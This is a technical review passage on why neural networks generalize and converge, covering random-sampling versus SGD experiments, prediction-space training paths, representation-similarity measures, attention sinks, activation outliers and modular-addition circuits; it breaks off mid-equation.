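Sampling at random until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches random sampling when the layers are infinitely wide. A million samples from it mostly gave the same few functions, with probabilities typically within a factor of ten of SGD's. The average test error was 1.61% for the samples and 1.88% for SGD.

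Their explanation concerns the network before training. If P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and f fits the training data S, then

P(f given S) = P(f)/P(S)

P(S) is the same for every function that fits, so those that were common among random networks remain common among the networks that fit. Mingard and colleagues found that simple functions are far more common than complicated ones. They concluded that this is the main reason networks generalize, and that the choice of optimizer matters less. When they added a pooling layer, which combines neighbouring values in an image, the best function they had found became more likely under both sampling and Adam.

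This bias closely resembles developmental bias. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function, just as many genotypes can produce the same phenotype, and the functions that the most settings produce appear most often. But the comparison relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, and 100 test images can't distinguish functions that differ only on other images.

### Guess and check

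In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues did the sampling directly. Their "guess and check" method redrew every weight at random from between −1 and 1 until the network classified all its training images correctly. The number of attempts needed limited them to tiny tasks. Randomly guessing 16 two-way labels succeeds once in 65,536 attempts on average, and guessing 32 succeeds about once in four billion.

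Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 parameters, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. A network this flexible can fit its training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet in their comparison, the random networks that fitted the training images did surprisingly well on new ones, about as well as networks trained with SGD. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalize well take up much more of the space of weights than solutions that don't.

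For larger tasks, with 100 to 1,000 training images in ten classes, Chiang and colleagues used methods such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time and doesn't calculate gradients. These methods also performed about as well as SGD. However, a search that moves step by step through the landscape may have its own bias, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

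The comparison between SGD and guess and check was limited to networks with similar training losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. According to the paper, SGD would otherwise have done much better. The adjusted loss reflects the margin, which is how far the training examples are from the boundary between the classes. If SGD is biased toward large margins, comparing only networks with similar adjusted losses removes much of the effect of that bias.

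Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, drawn from the range −1 to 1. These weights made the network's scores so large that once the network classified every image correctly, the loss and its gradient nearly vanished and SGD almost stopped. The usual Kaiming initialization instead scales the starting weights to the size of each layer.

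Peleg and Hein made 2,000 LeNets by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. The average accuracy on new images was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from large weights | 83.6% |
| SGD from Kaiming initialization | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number doesn't change its classifications. When Peleg and Hein took random networks that already fitted the images and trained them further with SGD, nearly all improved.

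Random guessing on new images would give about 50%, so the architecture and 16 images make a large difference even without an optimizer. SGD adds another 13.5 percentage points, but only with suitable starting weights. The volume hypothesis explains why the typical solution is fairly good, but not why SGD reliably finds better ones. These better solutions must take up only a small part of the volume, or guess and check would find them more often.

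These results are harder to reconcile with those of Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD did slightly worse than sampling. They stopped most runs as soon as the network had fitted the training data, whereas Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through theirs. The longer training probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since SGD from good starting weights still beat guess and check after a single pass. The number of training examples may matter more. With 10,000 training images, most solutions that fit may be good, which would leave the optimizer less room to improve on the average.

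### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein also compared sampling with SGD as they made networks wider or deeper. An effect that appears with both methods probably comes from the architecture, while one that appears only with SGD must involve the optimizer. They tested LeNet, a small ResNet and a plain fully connected network on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Change | Guess and check | SGD |
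|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | About the same | More accurate |
| More layers | Less accurate | Less accurate or about the same |

Wider networks had larger margins when trained with SGD, but barely larger ones when produced by sampling. Widening the layers also did not change the chance that a random network fitted the training images. The benefit of width therefore comes from how SGD uses the extra units, not from a larger share of good solutions. Chiang and colleagues reported that wider random networks do better, but the result depended on how they adjusted the loss for the size of the weights. The trend reversed under the adjustment that Peleg and Hein preferred, so Peleg and Hein based their conclusions on accuracy alone.

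Even the narrowest network had weights that would have worked well. When Peleg and Hein trained it on 400 images, the network fitted them all and did well on new ones. With only a few images, SGD didn't find such weights. Some of the advantage of large networks may therefore be specific to the optimizers people use, and a different optimizer might do as well with a smaller network.

Adding layers made random networks less likely to fit the training images, and the networks that did fit were less accurate. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth is always harmful. Deep networks often do very well with plenty of data, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images when they compared the two methods. Nobody can run guess and check on thousands of images to see whether the pattern reverses with more data.

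### A proof for random solutions

Theory can cover networks that are too large to sample. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a hypothetical training method that picks weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the data, with no preference for simple solutions. They prove that this method still generalizes if a much smaller network could explain the data and there are enough examples.

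The proof relies on the many ways to place a small network inside a large one. If a small network needs only five units in each layer, the large one has many spare units, and their incoming weights hardly matter as long as their outgoing weights are close to zero. One good small network therefore corresponds to a large volume of good settings in the large network. Earlier proofs counted settings whose weights could take only certain fixed values. Madhow and Wang allow any value within a range, so they had to show that the small network still works when all its weights shift slightly.

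Suppose that the large network has width W and depth D, the small one has width w and depth d, and there are n training examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network is wrong by more than a set tolerance is at most about

(w × d × W × D)/n

This form of the bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the width of the large network doubles the bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. The bound is lower when a smaller network can explain the data, even if nobody knows how small that network is. Madhow and Wang prove a similar result for data with some wrong labels.

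The theorem supports the claim that networks can generalize without help from an optimizer, and it applies to ReLU networks of any depth. But it gives only an upper limit on the error, which is informative only when n is much larger than w × d × W × D. It doesn't cover the 16-image experiments, where SGD did much better than random sampling, or predict how large SGD's advantage would be in a modern network.

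## Whether differently trained networks come out alike

Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, because reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, rearranges its weights without changing its output. Networks with different architectures often don't have the same number of weights. Researchers therefore assess whether differently trained networks are alike by comparing their predictions or their representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode inputs.

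### A common path through prediction space

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared networks by their predictions. A network that sorts N images into C classes gives C probabilities for each image, so its predictions form a list of N × C numbers. That list is a point in the "prediction space", which is shared by all networks that classify the same images, whatever their architecture. The probabilities for each image add up to one, so the space has N × (C − 1) dimensions, or 450,000 for the 50,000 training images and 10 classes of CIFAR-10.

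Networks usually start near "ignorance", the point where every class has the same probability, and those that train well end near "truth", the point where the correct class has a probability of one.

If two networks give the probabilities p and q, the distance between them is

distance = −(average, over all images, of log S), where S is the sum of √(p × q) over the classes

Identical predictions have a distance of zero. For a single image with two classes, the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.07 apart, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are 0.51 apart. With ten classes, a prediction that gives every class equal probability ("ignorance") is 1.15 from one that gives the correct class a probability of 1 ("truth").

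Some networks learn faster than others, so two that follow the same path can be far apart on it after the same number of training steps. Mao and colleagues therefore measured each network's progress along the shortest route from giving every class equal probability to predicting the correct class with certainty, and compared networks that had made equal progress.

They trained 2,296 networks on CIFAR-10, using a fully connected architecture, a vision transformer and several convolutional architectures, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The runs also differed in optimizer (two forms of SGD, and Adam), learning rate, batch size, weight decay, random seed, and whether the researchers flipped and cropped the training images. About 70 snapshots of each run gave 151,407 points in the prediction space.

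These points could have been scattered through hundreds of thousands of dimensions, but a three-dimensional map preserved 76% of the pattern of distances between them, and a 50-dimensional map preserved 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, a three-dimensional map preserved 84%.

The largest remaining differences were between architectures. Convolutional networks formed one group, and fully connected networks and transformers formed another. Within each group, networks at equal progress were only about 0.1 apart on average. The optimizer had the next largest effect, while weight decay and the learning rate made little difference. A ResNet with 44 million parameters followed almost the same path as one with 0.3 million, but got further along it in the same number of steps.

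The networks differed more on images they hadn't trained on. The median error rate on these was 39.7% for the fully connected networks and 9.6% for the large ResNet. Networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes, even when their optimizers differed.

Part of the agreement on training images is automatic, because the usual ways of drawing starting weights make every network begin by giving each label roughly equal probability, and training then pushes every network towards the same labels. The detailed comparison of paths also left out networks that never fitted all the training images. The middle of the path is more interesting because it depends on the order in which a network learns the images. Mao and colleagues suggest that all the networks learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last.

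Networks that follow the same path can still differ in other respects. SGD and AdamW can both fit the training images, one with neural collapse and the other without, and a space based only on predictions may not show this difference.

### Data and starting points

To find out why the networks share a path, Mao and colleagues replaced the photographs with random numbers. One dataset varied far more in some directions than in others, as photographs do, and the other varied equally in all directions. When training began near ignorance, ten dimensions captured 87% of the pattern of distances for both datasets, so a low-dimensional path doesn't require uneven data. But with uneven data, networks that began at very different points soon joined the same path. The researchers concluded that the structure of ordinary datasets and the common starting point both contribute.

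*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, makes a stronger case that the data explains why the networks' paths are simple. Deep networks can fit even random labels, so rigidity can't be the explanation. The researchers trained linear models directly on the pixels of CIFAR-10. These models have no hidden layers and can't fit the images perfectly, but they passed through a similar region of prediction space. A map built only from the linear models also represented the deep networks fairly well.

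Linear models follow a simple path because gradient descent learns fastest in the directions where the data vary most. With squared error, if the variation along direction i is λᵢ and the learning rate is α, the error in that direction after t steps is

(1 − αλᵢ)ᵗ × the error at the start

Suppose that λ starts at 1 and falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7, from each direction to the next, and that α is 0.5. After ten steps, only 0.1% of the error remains in the first direction, but 91% remains in the fifth. Early in training, the model therefore moves almost entirely in a few directions, which the data determine. It moves in more directions if it trains for more steps or if its starting weights are larger relative to those of the true solution.

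This proof covers linear models and some close relatives, so applying it to deep networks relies on the resemblance between their paths. That resemblance is still good evidence, because a linear model and a vision transformer have very little architecture in common. They share the images, a gradient-based optimizer and a starting point near ignorance. These experiments make a particular architecture an unlikely cause of the shared path, but they don't separate the effect of the data from the effects of the optimizer and the starting point.

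### The same recipe with another seed

Language models are too expensive to train 2,296 times, but researchers have repeated the training of some smaller ones. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new versions of Pythia, a family of language models with public data and code. Together with the five existing runs, this gave ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed.

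The runs went through the same phases at about the same time. At every size, the models began to answer test questions better than chance after about 1,000 of their 143,000 training steps. The researchers also trained small classifiers to read grammatical and other information from the models' internal activity. This information became readable on a similar schedule in every seed, and the amount depended mainly on the model's size. However, two networks can contain the same information and arrange it differently, so this is only indirect evidence that their representations match.

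The individual answers agreed much less. The researchers compared each run with the first using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree by chance on a quarter of the questions, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of them. Two models trained with the same recipe can therefore have nearly the same accuracy yet give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

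Two of the ten runs at the largest size also had sudden jumps in their loss and ended with unusual accuracy. Changing only the seed can evidently disturb a run, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens in larger models.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of a much smaller model, with three million parameters and 16 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier text. They made many small random changes to the weights and recorded whether changes that damaged a given head also made a particular token, or piece of text, harder to predict. This gave one number per head for each token in its context. They then used a standard program to plot the tokens in two dimensions, with tokens that depended on the heads in similar ways close together.

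The picture starts as a thin, almost uniform strip. During training, it thickens and separates into bands for the beginnings of words, the ends of words, numbers and so on. The researchers call this the model's "body plan", and found much the same arrangement in all four seeds they trained. A cluster of spaces and line breaks, which they named the "spacing fin", also grows out from the strip. They studied one seed far more closely than the rest, and the program that draws the picture can distort large-scale distances, so the broad arrangement is more reliable than the details.

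Comparing runs with different seeds can show how much of a result is due to chance, but not whether the rest comes from the landscape, the data or some other part of the recipe, because every run shares all of these. In the case of the spacing fin, Wang and colleagues point out that spaces matter so much in their model partly because its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, often treats a space as a separate token. More seeds would not have tested this explanation, because every run would have used the same tokenizer.

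### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world more alike as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture or if one learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. On this view, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and capable networks become alike because they recover that world from their data.

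Testing the hypothesis requires a way to compare representations, and researchers mostly use two. For the first, centered kernel alignment (CKA), one gives the same n inputs to both networks and puts each network's activity in a table with a row for every input. After subtracting the average of each column from tables X and Y,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one rotates or uniformly rescales a representation.

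The other measure is the share of nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. For each input, one finds its k nearest inputs in each network, counts how many are in both sets, and divides by k. The score is the average over all inputs.

The two measures can give opposite answers. Suppose that three networks represent each of six words by a single number:

| | cat | dog | car | bus | rose | tulip |
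|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Network C | 0 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 14 | 21 |

Networks A and B both put cat next to dog, car next to bus and rose next to tulip, so with k = 1 they share every nearest neighbour. But B has swapped the animals and the vehicles. With one number per input, CKA is the square of the correlation, so the CKA between A and B is only 0.25. Network C keeps the overall order of A, so its CKA with A is 0.81, but dog is now closest to car and bus to rose. Only cat and tulip keep their nearest neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour score for A and C is one third.

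### Correcting for size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger networks score higher partly because they are larger. A wide network represents each input by many numbers, and when there are more numbers than inputs, some will match by chance. For two unrelated tables of random numbers with n rows and d columns, CKA is roughly

d/(n + d)

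Gröger and colleagues tested networks on 1,024 inputs. With that many inputs, this chance score is about 0.16 for 200 columns and about 0.89 for 8,000. Real activity is less evenly spread than random numbers, so its chance score is usually lower, but the score still tends to rise with width. The chance score for shared neighbours is k/(n − 1), or about 1% when k is 10, however wide the networks are.

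Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 chances to find a good match, and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304.

The correction is simple. For a comparison of images with text, one shuffles the captions so that each image has the wrong one, then repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows how high a score chance alone can produce. If t is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

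(score − t)/(1 − t)

or zero if the original score is below t. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs, each with one language model and one vision network. Before the correction, both measures rose with the language model's capability. The correction reduced the correlation with capability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, but left it near 0.85 for shared neighbours. As the language models became more capable, the networks became more similar in which inputs they placed close together, but not in the distances between them. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say it refines the original hypothesis without refuting it.

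A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, and the 204 pairs are far from independent because they come from only three families of language models and five of vision networks. Still, the contrast between the two measures is large, and it also appeared when the researchers replaced the images with videos.

The correction probably weakens the original hypothesis less than it seems to. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only a very weak trend for CKA. Huh and colleagues' main evidence was shared neighbours, which remain after the correction.

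You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object to the word "local". Shared neighbours and CKA differ both in scale and in what they compare, since the first depends only on which inputs are close together and the second depends on numerical distances. To separate these two differences, they add a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores exact distances. For each representation, they join all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the connected network of links with the smallest possible total length, and then count how many links two representations share.

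In the six-word example, each tree joins neighbouring points along the line. Networks A and C share all five links but only a third of their nearest neighbours. A and B share three links.

You et al. applied the same kind of correction and found that agreement on these links also generally increased with capability, which is good evidence that the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. They then reduced the credit for each shared neighbour or link if the two networks gave it different lengths. A stricter penalty produced lower scores and a flatter trend at both scales. Some of that was inevitable, because at the strictest setting a 1% difference in length removes practically all the credit. Defenders of the hypothesis can still claim that capable networks increasingly agree on which things belong together across a whole set of inputs, but the evidence for a common set of distances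 is much weaker.

### Untrained networks

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that trained language models were less alike than models with random weights. They gave models from eight families 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. If trained networks were alike because they had learned about the same world, the untrained ones should have been less alike. They concluded that much of the similarity comes from the architecture.

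Network size could explain the high score instead. Many models with around seven billion parameters represent each token by 4,096 numbers. With 800 questions, the formula for random tables gives 4,096/4,896, or about 0.84, close to the untrained models' uncorrected CKA of 0.864. The formula leaves out any real relation between the models, so it can't show that size is the whole explanation, but the score is only weak evidence that untrained networks have much in common.

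That leaves the lower score of the trained models to explain. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, reports an even larger reversal for one pair of models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and suggests a cause. Trained language models often have a few activations that are far larger than the rest. CKA then depends mostly on those few, and if they don't match, the score collapses. The middle layers of the two models gave these results:

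| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Shared neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Training made the two models three to six times as similar, measured by shared neighbours. Architecture alone can't explain the increase, since the untrained models had the same architectures. The comparison covered only one pair of models and a small set of words, so someone should repeat it on the models that Usama and Chang used.

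Other results from Usama and Chang are harder to attribute to the measure. The models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong than on those most got right, both by CKA (0.897 against 0.830) and by shared neighbours (0.645 against 0.584). If representations converge because they capture reality, the models should be more alike on the questions most of them got right. This was true for mathematics, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation, although Usama and Chang acknowledge that this explanation needs independent support.

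They also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. This suggests that the models encode a question in similar ways but differ in how they arrive at an answer. That would fit the moderate agreement between Pythia seeds.

### The shared recipe

The language models in these comparisons come from different companies but are built in very similar ways. Nearly all are transformers that learn to predict the next token, and developers generally train them with Adam or a similar optimizer on heavily overlapping web text. If such models agree, the cause could be the structure of the world, the text they share, the architecture or the optimizer. Researchers can't separate these causes by comparing more models of the same kind.

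Comparisons between vision and language networks are better in this respect, because the two usually learn from different data. But the vision networks that Gröger and colleagues tested are mostly transformers too, and one family, CLIP, learns from captioned images. A resemblance between CLIP and a language model could come from text that both were trained on.

Cárdenas Piepereit tried to separate the effect of architecture from the effects of developer and training data by comparing four models. Three of them process text in one direction, while the part of FLAN-T5 used in the comparison processes it in both. CKA in the middle layers was between 0.16 and 0.42 among the first three models, and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. This suggests that architecture matters more than the developer, but each model came from a different developer, so the comparison could not measure the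 effect of sharing one. FLAN-T5 also differs from the others in its training data and task. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, scores among the first three overlapped almost completely with their scores against FLAN-T5, and Cárdenas Piepereit calls this evidence inconclusive.

A stronger test keeps most of the networks' design and training the same and changes one part. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on networks that predict what will happen next in a simulated environment, such as a maze or a table with a rope on it. Each network had an encoder, already trained on other images and then frozen, that turned the scene into numbers, and a predictor that learned how those numbers would change after an action. The predictors had the same architecture and training task, so the networks differed mainly in their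 encoders.

The researchers chose one well-performing predictor as a reference and measured how many neighbours the others shared with it. Predictors with transformer encoders mostly became more similar to the reference during training, even when their encoders had learned in quite different ways, but the predictor with a ResNet encoder did not. In most cases, similarity after the first pass through the data was lower than between the encoders themselves and rose again later, so the predictors' similarity did not simply carry over from their encoders.

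A shared task and a shared predictor were therefore not enough to make all the networks alike, and the encoder's architecture is one possible reason. The ResNet version was also the worst at most of the tasks. In one that involved pushing an object into place, it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 68% to 90% for the others. Its predictor may have stayed different because it had learned less about the environment, in which case a better convolutional encoder might make the predictor more like the others. Li and colleagues think that similarity and performance were partly independent, but this is difficult to establish with only one convolutional encoder.

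There is also some direct evidence that data matter. Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and text-embedding models (networks that turn a passage into a list of numbers for searching or sorting) represent common English words. The more frequent a word was, the more the models agreed on which words were its nearest neighbours. Their disagreement shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have about half the disagreement. Random error usually falls in the same way as a sample grows.

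This comparison keeps each pair of models fixed and changes only the word, so differences between the models' architectures or optimizers can't explain the trend. The trend supports the view that models agree where they have seen enough data. Bangachev and colleagues propose that models agree on a pattern of attributes, such as being an animal or being red, each of which applies to relatively few things. However, frequent words also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as tending to be shorter and being less likely to be split into pieces by tokenizers, which could make them easier for any two models to represent alike.

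## Four traits of trained networks traced to their causes

Researchers have traced some traits of trained networks to their causes by training new models and changing one part of the training recipe at a time. They have done this fairly thoroughly for attention sinks and activation outliers, and less thoroughly for emergent misalignment and the method a network uses for modular addition.

### Attention sinks

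An attention head gives each token it can see a score, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the tokens' value vectors (the information each one offers) in proportion to those weights. In most language models, the softmax function calculates the weights:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens)

Each head's attention weights are positive and add up to one. Many heads put most of this weight on the first token, even when it is an unimportant word. Researchers call this an attention sink.

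In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In GPT2-XL, 77% of heads had one, as did 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. Sinks appeared in every model family they tested, even in a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters, and even when the text was random tokens.

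The usual explanation is that a head often has nothing useful to add. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites a head in the model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. Putting that attention on the first token has little effect on the output, because the first token's value vector is usually very small. In a 100-token text where every other token has a score of zero, the first token needs a score of about 9.2 to take 99% of the attention.

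The first token is also the only one that every other token can attend to, since these heads attend only backwards. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) relaxed this rule for the first ten tokens, and the fifth became the sink instead. Gu and colleagues moved the sink to the second token by replacing the first two tokens of each training text with random ones. The sink's position therefore depends on the data and on which tokens can attend to which.

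Gu and colleagues tested whether softmax causes sinks by training small models with a sigmoid function, which independently turns each score into a number between zero and one.

| Attention weights | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% |
| Sigmoid, with no fixed sum | 0.4% |
| Sigmoid, rescaled to add up to one | 30.2% |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the weights must add up to one, so this requirement must explain why they behave differently. All three models predicted text about equally well. In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with the free sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5% and made predictions slightly worse.

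Kaul and colleagues made a smaller change, adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax. If 100 tokens all have a score of −10, ordinary softmax gives each of them 1% of the attention, but with the extra 1, all 100 together get only about 0.5%. In a GPT2-style model, this cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%. The extra 1 has the same effect as an invisible token with a score of zero and no content, so one could also say that the change builds a sink into the architecture. When Gu and colleagues gave each head an artificial token with no content, the sinks likewise moved from the first token to the artificial one.

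Ran-Milo proves that softmax models cannot avoid sinks on one artificial task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. A softmax head that spreads its attention over ordinary tokens can output zero only by shrinking their values to almost nothing, which leaves it nothing to average when the trigger arrives. Any single-layer softmax model that does the task well enough must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. This holds for any weights that work, whichever optimizer found them. For models with more layers, the theorem guarantees only that there is a sink somewhere in the network. A model that uses ReLU instead of softmax can do the task without a sink.

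However, softmax doesn't produce sinks if a head has another way to switch itself off. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept softmax but added a gate, which multiplies the head's output by numbers between zero and one that depend on the current token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and predictions improved slightly. The share fell only to 30.1% when all the heads shared one set of gate values, and only to 36.4% when the gate was the same for every input. Removing the sink evidently requires a gate that can switch off each head separately, and only when that head has nothing to contribute.

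The number of heads with a sink also depends on the training setup. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a series of seven-billion-parameter models, and 46% of the heads in their standard version had a sink. In training another version, they counted only the errors on tokens after roughly the first thousand in a text. This version had the same architecture and predicted equally well, but only 13% of its heads had a sink. They conclude that sinks mainly help a head ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

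The evidence therefore supports a conditional rule, like the one for leaf spirals. Sinks form if a head's weights must add up to one, training often rewards the head for adding nothing, and the head has no gate. Sinks are common because most language models have met all three conditions. Sun and colleagues also found that the share of heads with a sink ranged from about 19% to 57% depending on the learning rate, but all their models used AdamW. Ran-Milo's theorem suggests that another optimizer wouldn't remove the need for sinks in a task like his, but the theorem isn't a test on a large language model.

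### Activation outliers

A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each block of layers adds something to the list. Most of these numbers, or coordinates, stay small, but a few can become enormous. In Sun and colleagues' standard model, the largest value was 3,818. The extreme values occur mainly at the first token and at punctuation, though some coordinates are unusually large at every token. In the Llama and Qwen models they examined, over 98% of the vocabulary produced extreme values when placed at the start of a text.

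Outliers are a practical problem because engineers often store a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. If 256 levels have to cover the range from −1,000 to 1,000, the levels are about 8 apart, and a value of 1 rounds to zero.

Sinks and outliers often involve the same tokens, so some researchers suspected a common cause. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing one part of their model at a time. All the versions in the table predicted text about equally well.

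| Change to the model | Heads with a sink | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| A squashing function instead of normalization | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head | 6.4% | 186 |
| Errors counted only late in the text | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 |

Normalization rescales a token's whole list of numbers to a standard length. Most language models do this at the start of each block, but the block then adds its output to the unnormalized list. A large value can therefore pass through many blocks until a late one cancels it. If each block also normalizes its output, it can't add such a large value.

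In the usual arrangement, an outlier can also help make a sink. Suppose a token's list has 4,096 numbers, one of them 3,000 and the rest around 1. After normalization, the large number becomes about 64 and the others about 0.02. All tokens with the same outlier now look almost the same, which gives the heads a fixed target. But the table shows that sinks can form without large outliers, and that outliers can grow tenfold while sinks become rarer. Qiu and colleagues also found that a gate on the value vectors cut the largest values from 1,053 to 125, yet the first token still received 29.7% of the attention.

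Kaul and colleagues looked for the cause in the optimizer. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the numbers' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. Kurtosis is about 3 for numbers from a normal distribution, but about 825 if 999 numbers come from a standard normal distribution and one more is 100. GPT2-style models had a kurtosis of 140 when trained with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which, like Adam, scales each weight's step separately) and about 3 with SGD.

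That comparison has a weakness, because the SGD model also made the worst predictions and might have developed outliers if it had learned more. Kaul and colleagues therefore designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients into different coordinates, applies Adam's scaling, and rotates the result back. Together with their change to softmax, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model's predictions worse.

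A simplified example with two weights shows why rotation matters. Suppose the gradient for weight A is always 0.001, while the gradient for weight B alternates between 1 and −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand steps of gradient descent move A by 0.01. Adam scales A's steady gradient up to about 1, so it moves A by about 10. B hardly moves in either case.

If the axes are rotated by 45°, each new coordinate is a mixture of A and B. The alternating gradient then contributes to both coordinates and dominates Adam's measure of gradient size in each, so Adam no longer magnifies the steady part and A moves by only about 0.014. Gradient descent moves A by 0.01 whatever the axes. Adam can therefore build up a large value along one of its own axes that it wouldn't build up in other directions. This would explain why outliers appear in particular coordinates, and Kaul and colleagues found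 the largest weights in the parts of the network that feed those coordinates.

Other experiments also link outliers to the optimizer. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that rotated versions of the optimizers AdamW and AdaFactor produced smaller outliers than the standard versions. So did increasing ε, a constant in Adam, which makes Adam's steps more like those of gradient descent. *S2D* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that the extreme size of outliers comes mostly from the optimizer, even though their directions carry meaningful information.

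This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' results, since they greatly reduced the outliers while still using AdamW. The two results can both be right if outliers need both an optimizer that favours certain coordinates and an architecture that lets large values accumulate, because changing either one would then be enough to remove them. To find out how the two causes interact, someone would have to train models with every combination of optimizer and normalization and measure outliers the same way each time. Sun and colleagues reported the largest value, while Kaul and colleagues mainly reported kurtosis, so their numbers can't simply be combined.

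The choice of measure may also explain why Kaul and colleagues still found outliers after their new softmax removed the sinks, while Gu and colleagues found none in models with free sigmoid attention. Gu and colleagues compared the overall size of the first token's list with that of other tokens' lists, which would miss a coordinate that is unusually large at every token.

### Modular addition

Some networks always get the same answers but calculate them differently. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Researchers often train small networks on this task because they can work out in detail what the networks have learned.

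The networks typically place the numbers around a circle. If p is the number at which counting wraps round, the number a has the angle

x = 2πka/p

where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. A network usually uses several circles with different values of k.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues described two ways to add numbers on such a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. On a 12-hour dial, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can do this by multiplying coordinates, because

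cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

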